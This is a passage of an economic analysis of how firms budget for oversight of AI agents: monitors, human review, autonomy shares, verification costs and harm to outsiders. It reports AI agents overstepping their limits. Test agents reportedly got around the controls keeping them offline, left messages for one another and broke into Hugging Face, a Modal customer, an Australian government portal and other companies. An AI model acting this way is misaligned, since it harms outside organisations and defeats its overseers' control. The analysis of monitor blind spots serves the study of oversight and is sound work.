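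Testers also stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor let through. Requiring both the monitor and the tester to approve each command would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

If reviewers recognised only 13.6% of the harmful actions that a monitor flagged, the cost per catch in the first example would rise from $560 to about $4,100. That estimate is probably too high, because someone whose job is to review alerts expects trouble, whereas the testers were trying to finish a coding task and were not protecting their own work. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its monitor does better than people.

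In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. This suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Most permission requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

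Even an attentive reviewer can miss a mistake that doesn't show in the result. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology lab that tests agents on routine research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the lab's test. The researchers found the error only when they went through the agent's steps.

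Checking the method required an expert, although the answer alone could have been checked quickly. Sometimes an expert can find a shortcut. For another task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The legs should alternate when the fly walks, so he or she could see at a glance whether the analysis had gone badly wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if every label were off by one video frame.

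Passi and Singh conclude that reviewers need dedicated time, training and the authority to stop an agent. They also argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. Fieldwork in a lab can show how oversight fails in this way, but not how often.

### When checking costs more than a firm will pay

Catalini, Hui and Wu use two costs to explain why firms would leave agents unchecked. The cost to automate a task is i/K, where i is the difficulty of the task and K is computing power combined with the knowledge available to train on. The cost to verify the result is

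w·t/S,

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. Reading the work may take only minutes, but Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approves it remains responsible until any mistake comes to light. The verification budget, B, is the most that a firm will pay to check the task.

A firm uses an agent when automating the task costs less than the human wage, and checks the agent's work when verification costs less than B. Suppose w is $100 an hour, S is 4 and B is $80. If the outcome of a task is clear after two hours, verification costs $50 (100 × 2 ÷ 4), so the firm checks the work. If the outcome takes eight hours to become clear, verification costs $200, so the firm uses the agent without checking its work. Catalini and colleagues call such tasks the runaway risk zone, where the firm profits privately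 from deploying agents unverified. If stricter liability raised B to $250, the firm would check both tasks.

Under these formulas, agents eventually become cheaper than people at every task as K grows, but the cost of human verification doesn't fall. Experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend practising. If agents start doing half of the work that people learn from, and no other training replaces it, experience eventually halves and the cost to verify doubles. Raising B, training more experts and detecting errors sooner all increase the share of work that firms can afford to verify.

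The formulas are assumptions, as is the idea that people practise less as agents improve. Catalini and colleagues also take w, B and the growth of computing as given in the core model, and estimate none of these from data. The model therefore shows how a growing gap between automation and verification could arise, but doesn't measure its size. B matters most for a single firm, which can set it by the marginal rule.

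### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues assume that firms can replace human verification with AI at a cost that falls as computing grows, which could close the gap. But they also assume that agents drift from what people want κ times as fast when AI does the checking, where κ is much larger than 1, because the agent and its monitor tend to make the same mistakes.

Shared errors can certainly make a second monitor less useful. If two monitors each miss a share m of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss

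m² + ρ·m(1 − m).

If two monitors each miss 10% of problems and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they miss 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, they miss 10%, and the firm gains nothing from the second monitor.

How much errors overlap depends partly on which monitors a firm combines. Cunningham and colleagues trained probes and separate classifiers on similar data. They found that a probe and a classifier agreed less closely than two classifiers did, and that pairing the probe with a classifier caught more. A firm can therefore reduce the penalty by choosing monitors that work in different ways, though it can't remove it.

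In Anthropic's experiment, a monitor built on Claude did far better than people, which is also evidence against a large disadvantage relative to human review, at least for obvious dangers. The experiment is weaker evidence about subtle errors that an agent and its monitor would both miss, which could well include a bad method that happens to give the right answer.

### Whether checking can keep up

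Pessimists argue that human review can't grow as fast as agents' work. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate and five minutes a review, a million actions a day need about ten full-time reviewers, and 100 million need about 1,000. Srikumar and Nguyen point to computer security, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout. A firm whose agents take ten times as many actions must cut its false-alarm rate to a tenth to keep the same number of reviewers.

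One reason for optimism is that automated checks keep getting better and need less computing. Besides the fall from 23.7% to about 1%, Anthropic found in 2025 that a monitor that added one layer's worth of computing to a model slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25%. After outside testers helped improve Claude Code's monitor, its miss rate on their test cases fell from 12% to 7%. The number of alerts that reach people can also stay manageable. LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment* reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced about 1,000 conversations for human review over the period covered, and that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported themselves.

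For routine actions, the optimists have the better evidence. Having a person approve each action costs far more than an automated check and, in Anthropic's experiment, caught far less. But monitoring costs can also rise. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The pessimists have a stronger case on complicated jobs, because the firm still needs an expert's time to check whether the agent did the work properly.

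A firm that relies on cheap monitors also has to find out what they miss. If one in every million actions is harmful and gets past the monitor, a firm that reviews actions at random for $5 each would spend about $5m for each one it finds. Planting known dangerous actions, as Anthropic did with its testers, is much cheaper. With a thousand of them at $5 each, the firm could measure a catch rate of about 90% to within two percentage points, but only for the kinds of dangerous action it thought to plant.

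## How much autonomy a firm gives its agents

A firm decides both how much to spend on overseeing its agents and what they may do without approval, and each choice affects the other. It needs many reviewers if a person must approve every payment, but may need none if its agents do nothing riskier than sort email.

### When an agent should ask

An agent facing a single action can go ahead and risk a mistake, or it can ask a person, which costs the person's time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out when asking is cheaper. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c the cost of a review and w the cost of a mistake. Acting costs (1 − p)w on average and asking costs c, so the agent should ask whenever

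p < 1 − c/w.

If a review costs $5 and a wrong payment costs $100, the agent should pay without asking only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If a wrong payment costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.95%.

Someone has to estimate p, and an agent's own estimate is often poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for the case at hand, then let it choose between acting and asking. One model was as likely to act as to ask when the accuracy was about 53%, while four others reached that point only above 90%. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. When they withheld the accuracy figure, the models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's implied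 accuracy averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for loans and up to 27 points too high for toxic comments.

Instructions helped only some models. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake is four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices from 62% to 64%. When it could also reason at length first, the share reached 79%. Training on worked examples raised it to 100%, but when the trained model wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up and its share fell to about 84%. Firms now have stronger models than these eight, but they would still be unwise to assume, without testing, that an agent asks at the right moments.

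### The share of actions that go unreviewed

Most firms set rules for whole classes of action rather than a threshold for each action. Darapaneni and colleagues describe such a rule by the autonomy share, a, the fraction of an agent's actions that go ahead without human review. Reviewing an action costs c, and an unreviewed action does expected harm h. If mistakes were independent, the average cost per action would be c(1 − a) + ha. This cost is linear in a, so the firm should review everything if h is greater than c and nothing if h is smaller.

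Mistakes can spread, however, when one unreviewed action builds on another. An agent misled by a supplier's page, for instance, keeps placing bad orders until someone notices. To allow for this, Darapaneni and colleagues multiply h by (1 + βa), where β measures how strongly errors spread. The cost per action becomes

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Raising a slightly saves c in reviews and adds h + 2βha in harm. The two are equal at the best autonomy share, which is therefore

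a* = (c − h)/(2βh),

provided that the result lies between 0 and 1. Darapaneni and colleagues use β = 1.5, which makes an unreviewed action 2.5 times as harmful at a firm that reviews nothing as at one that reviews nearly everything. The table applies this to a $5 review.

| Expected harm, h | h as a share of c | Best autonomy share | Cost per action at the best share | Cost if the firm reviews everything | Cost if it reviews nothing |
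|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.2 | 100% | $2.50 | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| $1.50 | 0.3 | 78% | $3.64 | $5.00 | $3.75 |
| $3.00 | 0.6 | 22% | $4.78 | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| $4.00 | 0.8 | 8% | $4.96 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| $5.00 | 1.0 | 0% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $12.50 |

Full autonomy is cheapest when h is below a quarter of c, and full review is cheapest once h reaches c. In between, getting the exact share of reviewed actions wrong costs far less than choosing full autonomy when full review is cheapest, or the reverse. When h is $1.50, a firm that reviews nothing pays only 11 cents more per action than it has to. But a firm that believes h is $1 when it is $5 will review nothing and pay $12.50 per action instead of $5, an extra $7.5m over a million actions.

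Darapaneni and colleagues offer the formula as a conceptual model, not an estimate, and their β is only an illustration. They suggest that a firm could start measuring h and β by logging an agent's actions for a week and classifying each as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful. However, a week's log would almost certainly contain no serious incident.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, but real reviewers miss some. If they catch only a share s, and the mistakes they miss do not spread, the best autonomy share rises to (c − sh)/(2βh). At h = $3, it rises from 22% with perfect reviewers to 39% with reviewers who catch half of the mistakes. A firm with poor reviewers should therefore review less, because each review prevents less harm. It would probably do better to spend the money on access limits, or on finding out why its reviewers miss so much.

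Setting a single autonomy share for everything an agent does would be wasteful, because the firm would review harmless actions as often as dangerous ones. Darapaneni and colleagues expect a different share for each class of action, with two constraints. First, the law can require review regardless of cost. They hold that the share must be zero for decisions with legal effects on a person, which Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers. Second, the firm has a limited number of reviewers. If there are more actions to review than they can handle, it must hire more reviewers, accept more harm or give its agents less to do.

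### Spreading a fixed number of reviews

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. It also suggests reserving some decisions for people, so they keep the skills they need for reviewing. The formula for T(a) leaves out this benefit, which is a reason to choose a slightly lower autonomy share.

Reviewers can catch more harmful actions when their workload is capped. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a program gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends everything at or above a threshold to a human reviewer, who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the reviewer worse at judging even the most dangerous actions. Suppose the 100 riskiest actions of the day include eight harmful ones, and the next 200 include two. If reviewers catch 90% of harmful actions when they review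 100 actions but only 60% when they review 300, they stop 7.2 harmful actions on average with the higher threshold and 6 with the lower one. The best threshold depends on how busy the reviewers already are.

Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, considers how to divide supervised work among tasks that an agent does well and tasks that it does badly. If p is now the share of a task's outputs that the agent gets right before any correction, Azevedo gives the task a weight proportional to

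p√(p(1 − p)).

The weight is greatest for tasks that the agent gets right 75% of the time (p = 0.75). It falls to 77% of the maximum for tasks the agent gets right half the time, and to 30% for those it gets right 99% of the time. The reasoning is that reviewers rarely find anything to correct in the agent's strongest work, while most of its weakest work needs redoing anyway. The weight sets how much of each task the agent does under supervision, not how many hours reviewers spend on it.

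This rule doesn't account for how much a mistake costs, so a firm shouldn't use it alone. An agent that handles $1m transfers correctly 99% of the time has an expected loss of $10,000 per transfer if a mistake loses the whole sum. An agent that gets $100 orders right 75% of the time has an expected loss of at most $25 per order. The transfers need review more, although the rule gives them less than a third of the weight.

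Azevedo's formula for the minimum amount of review is probably more useful. If reviewers check a share k of the outputs and correct a share s of the errors they see, the final success rate is p + (1 − p)sk. To reach a target q, the firm needs

k ≥ (q − p)/((1 − p)s).

In Azevedo's example, the agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers correct 65% of the errors they see. To reach 80% accuracy, they must check at least 85% of outputs. Checking every output would raise accuracy to only 84%, so review alone can't meet a 90% target. A firm that needs 90% should improve the agent or the reviewers, or keep the task away from agents.

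Review can also make an agent look ready for more autonomy than it can handle. Azevedo reconstructed a software-development workflow of 2,400 items in which one stage had a success rate of 62% before correction and 90% after. A manager who saw only the 90% might remove the reviews that produced it. In Azevedo's simulations, firms that relied on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority. Firms can avoid this mistake by recording success rates both before and after correction. The position of a review also matters. In the reconstructed workflow, this stage fed three later checks, so correcting an error there protected all three.

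Most of this evidence comes from simulations that use the same assumptions as the formulas. Prioritising uncertain items and sending them to the right reviewer raised the simulated success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. Azevedo notes that the rule does no better than spreading supervision evenly when the agent is equally good at every task.

### How many agents to run together

Firms increasingly let one agent pass work to another. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handoff loses 3% of what the user intended, a chain of five agents loses about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%. They recommend that no agent pass on more authority than it received. This limits the damage an agent can do when it misunderstands a task, but doesn't reduce how much of the user's intent is lost along the chain.

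Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, treats the number of agents as something a firm chooses along with their rewards. In the basic model, the firm sees only the team's combined output, blurred by measurement error. It pays each agent according to this measured output, so the error makes the agents' pay uncertain. Each agent dislikes that uncertainty, and the firm has to compensate it. If the variance of the error is V·A·n^γ for a team of n agents, with γ greater than 1, the best team size is

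n = [1/((γ − 1)A·r·k·V)]^(1/γ).

Here r is the agents' dislike of risk, k is their cost of effort, and V and A set the amount of error. With γ = 2, A = 1 and r·k·V = 0.01, the firm should run ten agents. If V quadruples, it should run five.

The reward per unit of measured output stays the same in both cases, at half the value of the output. With a fixed team, greater error would lead the firm to weaken the reward, but shrinking the team removes just enough error for the firm to keep the reward the same. The reward stays exactly constant only if the error grows as a power of team size. Otherwise it changes, but by less than with a fixed team.

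The result may not carry over to the agents that firms use today. Ray justifies the dislike of risk by suggesting that a low payoff could use up an agent's budget and make it shut down. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so paying it for performance achieves nothing and the firm must rely on review and built-in limits. If they are right, r is zero and Ray's formula sets no limit on team size. A firm that can't see what its agents are doing may still have good reason to run fewer of them, but because of the mistakes it fails to notice rather than the pay they demand.

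Ray also adds a supervisor, which can be an AI agent, and finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers. Under the same assumptions about pay, this is a reason not to pair a strong agent with the cheapest available monitor.

### How widely to use AI

The formulas so far take the amount of work the firm gives its agents as fixed. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that decides how widely to use AI and how much to spend on security at the same time. The model has five quantities, all of them index numbers rather than dollars or percentages:

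- α is deployment, meaning how widely the firm uses AI.
- d is security spending, such as monitoring, threat detection and incident response.
- θ is the capability of the AI.
- μ is readiness, meaning how well the firm's processes suit AI.
- λ is severity, which determines how much damage a successful attack does. It is lower if the firm has already separated its data and restricted permissions.

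The firm's profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d.

The first term is the gain from using AI, and the second is the cost of reorganising work around it, which rises faster as deployment grows. The third is the expected loss from attacks, which is the chance that an attack succeeds, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. Wider deployment raises both the chance and the damage, because it gives attackers more ways in and more to damage.

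To find the best security spending, hold α fixed. One more unit of d reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)², and the firm should stop when this saving equals 1. That gives α + d = α√(λθ), and so

d = α(√(λθ) − 1).

If λθ is 1 or less, the firm should spend nothing. Otherwise, the chance of a successful attack falls to 1/√(λθ), which leaves an expected loss of √(λθ) per unit deployed. Security and remaining losses together cost 2√(λθ) − 1 per unit. Subtracting this from the gain of θ + μ leaves θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). The firm should expand until the cost of reorganising for one more unit, which is α, has risen to the same amount:

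α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ).

The table shows a firm with λ = 4 and μ = 6 as AI becomes more capable.

| Capability, θ | Deployment if attacks did no damage | Best deployment, α | Security per unit deployed | Total security, d | Chance that an attack succeeds | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 25% | 4.5 |
| 9 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 20 | 17% | 8 |

When capability (θ) rises from 1 to 4, the firm uses AI less and earns less from it, a decline Choi calls the deployment paradox. Each extra unit of capability adds 1 to the gain per unit deployed, but it also adds √(λ/θ) to the combined cost of security and losses. With λ at 4, that added cost is 2 when θ is 1, 1 when θ is 4, and two thirds when θ is 9. The cost therefore grows faster than the gain until θ reaches 4, after which better AI leads to wider use again. In general, the decline occurs only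 if λ is greater than 1, and it ends once θ exceeds λ.

The firm in the table can have good reason to refuse an upgrade. If its current AI has a capability of 1, moving to 4 would reduce its profit from 8 to 4.5, and moving to 9 would only bring it back to 8. The firm would gain only from a system with a capability above 9.

### Why access matters more than capability

Better AI reduces deployment in this model only because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data, software and decisions. The θ in the damage term stands for that access. If the firm in the table kept access at its original level, damage would be λα and the best deployment would be θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ. Deployment would then rise from 4 to 7 to 12 as capability rose from 1 to 4 to 9, and security per unit deployed would stay at 1.

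More capable agents plausibly get more access, since a firm usually buys a better agent to do work that the old one couldn't, and that work often needs new permissions. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than necessary and only 22% applied access rules consistently. This suggests that access is often too wide, but not that it widens as agents improve. Choi acknowledges that no existing dataset records how access changes with capability.

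By the same reasoning, the figures for fixed access are too optimistic. They assume that a more capable agent earns its full gain without new permissions, but an agent can't do much for the finance department if it can't open the finance system. Choi also doesn't consider that better AI might improve a firm's defences, which would weaken the paradox, or that attackers might choose their targets, which could strengthen it. Like much of the security literature, the model covers break-ins by outsiders but not agents' own mistakes, which wide access also makes more costly.

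A firm can also reduce λ by separating its systems so that a successful attack spreads less far. At a capability of 4, cutting λ from 4 to 1 raises the best level of deployment from 3 to 7. Total security spending falls from 9 to 7 even though the firm uses more than twice as much AI. Choi treats λ as fixed in the short run because this restructuring takes years. If each further step costs more than the last, a firm may rationally leave part of the work undone, which Choi calls "rational security debt".

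### What a small oversight budget can mean

A firm can respond to risk by deploying less AI, so low spending on oversight relative to potential losses does not by itself prove neglect. Choi illustrates this for four industries, with λ set in proportion to IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach. A breach costs a healthcare firm about 1.75 times as much as an industrial firm, yet the model's optimal security budget is 1.00 for both. The healthcare firm limits its risk by using about half as much AI. These numbers are illustrative, not data on what either industry spends.

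A firm with a large security budget can also underinvest relative to its private optimum. Suppose a firm with λ = 4, μ = 6 and a capability of 9 deploys the best amount, 4, but spends 9 on security instead of 20. It spends more than twice as much as the firm with a capability of 1, which needs only 4. But an attack on it has a 31% chance of success instead of 17%, and it loses 1.3 instead of making a profit of 8.

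Security spending per unit deployed is a better measure. The careful firm spends 1, which is its best value, while the careless firm spends 2.25 and its best value is 5. But the best value still depends on capability and severity, so an outsider also needs to know what the agents can reach and how far damage could spread. The autonomy share matters for the same reason, since a firm with two reviewers may be reviewing every risky action its agents take or almost none. A firm that says it has limited its agents' autonomy can support the claim with its permission lists and approval logs.

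## When the harm falls on outsiders

The example firm has so far set its oversight budget by its own losses. But a serious incident would also cost its customers and suppliers $40m, four times what it would cost the firm. If nobody makes the firm pay for this harm, it has no financial reason to spend more to prevent it. Outsiders still get some protection, because the oversight the firm buys to protect itself also makes an incident less likely.

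### Adding outsiders' losses to the budget

Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, extend the Gordon–Loeb model to cover external harm. In that model's terms, society wants the smallest value of

z + S(z,v)(L + E),

where E is the loss to outsiders. Only the size of the loss has changed, so the example firm's formula becomes

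z* = (√(av(L + E)) − 1)/a.

With a = 10 per $m, v = 0.2 and a total loss of $50m, the square root is 10 and the social optimum is $900,000, compared with the firm's private optimum of $347,000.

| Yearly average | Firm's choice | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | $347,000 | $900,000 |
| Chance of an incident | 4.5% | 2% |
| Firm's expected loss | $447,000 | $200,000 |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $1,789,000 | $800,000 |
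| Total cost | $2,583,000 | $1,900,000 |

Moving from the private optimum to the social optimum would cost the firm $306,000 a year and save outsiders $989,000, so stopping at the private optimum costs society about $683,000 a year. In principle, the outsiders could pay the firm to take more care and still be better off, but they are scattered, and few know in advance whose agent will harm them.

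The waste depends heavily on how much harm falls on outsiders. If an incident cost them $10m instead of $40m, the firm's choice would waste only about $77,000 a year. If it cost them $90m, the waste would be $2.1m a year.

Gordon and Loeb's ceiling on the best spend was 37% of the expected loss. External harm adds the expected external loss, vE, to that total, so it raises the ceiling by 37% of vE. Gordon and colleagues conclude from this that external harm justifies at most that much extra spending. For the example firm, the limit is $2.9m, but the best spend rises by only $553,000, or 7% of the $8m that outsiders can expect to lose without oversight.

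The 37% applies to the ceiling, and the best spend can rise by a larger share of the external loss if it starts far below its ceiling. Consider a firm that has an expected loss of $100,000 and should spend nothing if it counts only its own losses. If outsiders also have an expected loss of $100,000, the social optimum is $41,000, or 41% of the external loss. The ceiling also does not hold for oversight with large set-up costs, just as it did not when the firm counted only its own losses.

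When a firm can't buy oversight in small amounts, harm to outsiders may make no difference or a very large one. The example firm would hire the $1m round-the-clock response team even if it counted only its own losses. A firm that stood to lose only $5m would not, because cutting its risk from 20% to 4% would save it an expected $800,000 a year. If outsiders stood to lose another $40m, the team would save the firm and outsiders together an expected $7.2m a year, but the firm still wouldn't hire it.

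### Approving too little

The same gap appears when a firm decides how many of its agents' actions a person should review. With β at 1.5, Darapaneni and colleagues' formula gives a best autonomy share of 22% when a review costs $5 and an unreviewed action does $3 of expected harm.

If outsiders bear half of the harm, the firm counts only $1.50 of it and picks a share of 78%. The total cost to the firm and outsiders is then $6.17 per action, compared with $4.78 at the right share, so the firm's choice wastes about $1.4m over a million actions. Even reviewing every action would cost less, at $5 per action.

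### Agents that broke into other organisations

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into the systems of organisations that had never agreed to deal with them. Most of the agents were taking part in security tests.

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It began with a test of whether models could exploit software flaws, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. In July, agents stuck on the unsolved tasks got around the controls that kept them off the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data and credentials. One agent also broke into a customer's application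 on Modal, another cloud platform.

Hugging Face found the intrusion and did the clean-up itself. It used an AI model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for complete logs and for $100m of computing power that outside developers would use to build security tools. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026).

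Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, estimates that OpenAI itself used $4m to $15m worth of computing power on its investigation, although this may have come from its existing research budget. OpenAI also paused some training of its newest models.

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It now requires them for any such test of a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It is also moving untrusted code into more isolated environments. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

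Harm to outsiders is probably not the only reason the monitors were missing. OpenAI had a lot to lose too, because the agents also gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. One of its teams had seen an agent using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not grasp how serious the problem was. OpenAI seems to have misjudged its own interest, so it probably spent less on oversight than was best for itself, as well as less than was best for society.

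The Medicare case shows more clearly how harm can fall on someone outside the firm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the Australian government released. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information.

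OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell the agency until September 10, when it emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public. Agency staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later and spent several days confirming the flaw, with analysts working overnight. A government taskforce and a review by several agencies followed. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, also reported a possible compromise of three other government systems.

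Services Australia therefore did much of the work that OpenAI's agent had made necessary. The delay added to the agency's risk, because it went 12 weeks without knowing about the flaw and so could not fix it. Calling the agency promptly would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. The breach happened before OpenAI introduced its new monitoring rules. Those rules would cover a similar agent if it used a sufficiently capable model and ran in training or a test.

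After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for similar cases, and by September it had disclosed four in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Checking that the test environment was cut off from the internet would have been a cheap way to protect outsiders.

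A Meta model also entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google's model did the same to three companies. The victims presumably paid for at least some of their own investigations, as Hugging Face did.

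These cases are weak evidence about how often ordinary deployers' agents harm outsiders, because the developers were testing very capable models, often with safeguards reduced. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the Hugging Face test can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions. An ordinary deployer would normally have such safeguards, though its agents might have access to real customers' money and data.

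### What incidents cost firms and everyone else

Nobody has good figures for the external cost of agent incidents, but ordinary cyber incidents offer some comparisons. In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), Sasha Romanosky studied a database of more than 12,000 incidents. A typical incident cost the affected firm less than $200,000, which was about as much as the firm spent on computer security in a year and only 0.4% of its annual revenue. Romanosky concluded that firms may have little incentive to spend more on security. These costs include the losses of customers and other firms only if the affected firm has to cover them, so an incident that costs the firm little can still harm others.

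In 2014, hackers used a supplier's login to steal details of about 56 million payment cards from the American retailer Home Depot. According to the Council of Economic Advisers, the breach cost the company about $200m after insurance, while banks and credit unions spent an estimated $440m replacing cards and refunding fraud. Under the formula used for the example firm, a company facing this split of the losses would leave the risk of a breach about 1.8 times as high as it should be.

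That ratio is rough. The $440m is based on the credit unions' trade association's estimate of $8 per card, and the association had an interest in a high figure. Home Depot's costs included fines and legal fees, so some of its $200m may have gone to the card issuers.

In a larger case in July 2024, which involved no hacker, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4bn. CrowdStrike recorded about $34m in costs related to the outage for the following quarter and also gave customers discounts and free products. It had sent the update to everyone at once, and afterwards it began releasing such updates in stages.

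The outage also disrupted hospitals. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) found disrupted internet-connected services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals it examined, about a third. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care. The study measured the outages from outside the hospitals, so it could not determine how many patients were harmed. CrowdStrike disputed its findings. The $5.4bn estimate covers financial losses at large companies, so it leaves out any harm to patients.

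### Whether reputation and contracts close the gap

Firms that harm outsiders can lose customers, investors and business partners, so they may already pay for much of the harm indirectly. Even a partial penalty would help a great deal. Suppose an incident would cost the example firm $10m in lost business, equal to a quarter of the external harm, on top of its own $10m loss. Its private optimum would rise from $347,000 to $532,000, and the yearly waste would fall by more than two thirds, from $683,000 to about $214,000.

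Some firms have suffered far more than that. CrowdStrike's shares fell by more than a third in about two weeks, wiping out roughly $30bn of market value, several times the estimated losses of Fortune 500 companies. The Council of Economic Advisers found that shares in Equifax, a credit agency that lost more than 140 million people's records in 2017, fell 41% relative to the market within seven trading days. OpenAI had similar reasons to worry about its reputation. Forlini notes that its handling of the Hugging Face attack was likely to affect its share price when it listed.

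Such large falls are unusual, though. Across 290 cyber incidents reported between 2000 and January 2017, the Council found an average fall of 0.8% in the week after the news. The average was 0.56% when hackers stole personal data and 6.32% when they stole the firm's own intellectual property. The 6.32% figure rests on only five cases, but the difference fits the idea that investors care most about losses the firm must bear itself. The Council interprets the theft of personal data as mainly an external harm. The average fall across all incidents grew from 0.53% before 2014 to 1.01% afterwards, so investors may be taking incidents more seriously.

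The losses are also often temporary. CrowdStrike's shares had recovered by early 2025. Gordon and colleagues examined major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase and found that such breaches often hurt earnings that year but usually had no significant long-term financial effect. The Council mentions several studies in which share prices recovered completely, but warns that many of them did not properly compare the breached firms with similar firms that had no breach. Some firms may also have recovered because they improved their security.

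Contracts can make a firm pay for harm to its customers or partners, but they can also limit how much it owes. Delta Air Lines estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost it $500m, while CrowdStrike's lawyers argued that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. Negotiation sometimes leads to more oversight. When Home Depot settled with credit unions in 2017, it agreed to regular security assessments of suppliers with access to card data.

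Outsiders harmed by an AI agent have no contract to enforce and no business to take elsewhere. Services Australia was not a customer for the OpenAI agent that broke into its portal, so it had no order to cancel in response. Others may still act on an outsider's behalf. In September, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and accused it of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further intrusions. OpenAI says the suit is without merit (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

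Reputation also depends on people finding out who caused the harm. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) calls that attack the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, but the Medicare breach had happened unnoticed three weeks earlier. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that existing US transparency laws would not cover incidents like OpenAI's. If a developer can keep an incident quiet, it may avoid most of the penalty. Investors can also punish the wrong firm. After the Equifax breach, shares in its rivals TransUnion and Experian fell by an average of 18% relative to the market.

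Gordon and colleagues found more direct evidence in interviews with senior executives, who gave little or no consideration to external harm when deciding what to spend on cyber security. External harm may still have influenced them indirectly, since an executive who worries about reputation is partly responding to harm suffered by others. But the firms in the four case studies sharply increased their security spending as soon as they had a breach. External harm alone would not explain the jump, because a breach doesn't change who bears the loss. Either the firms had underestimated their own risk, or they expected a second breach to damage their reputation more than the first.

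## When the firm cannot or need not pay

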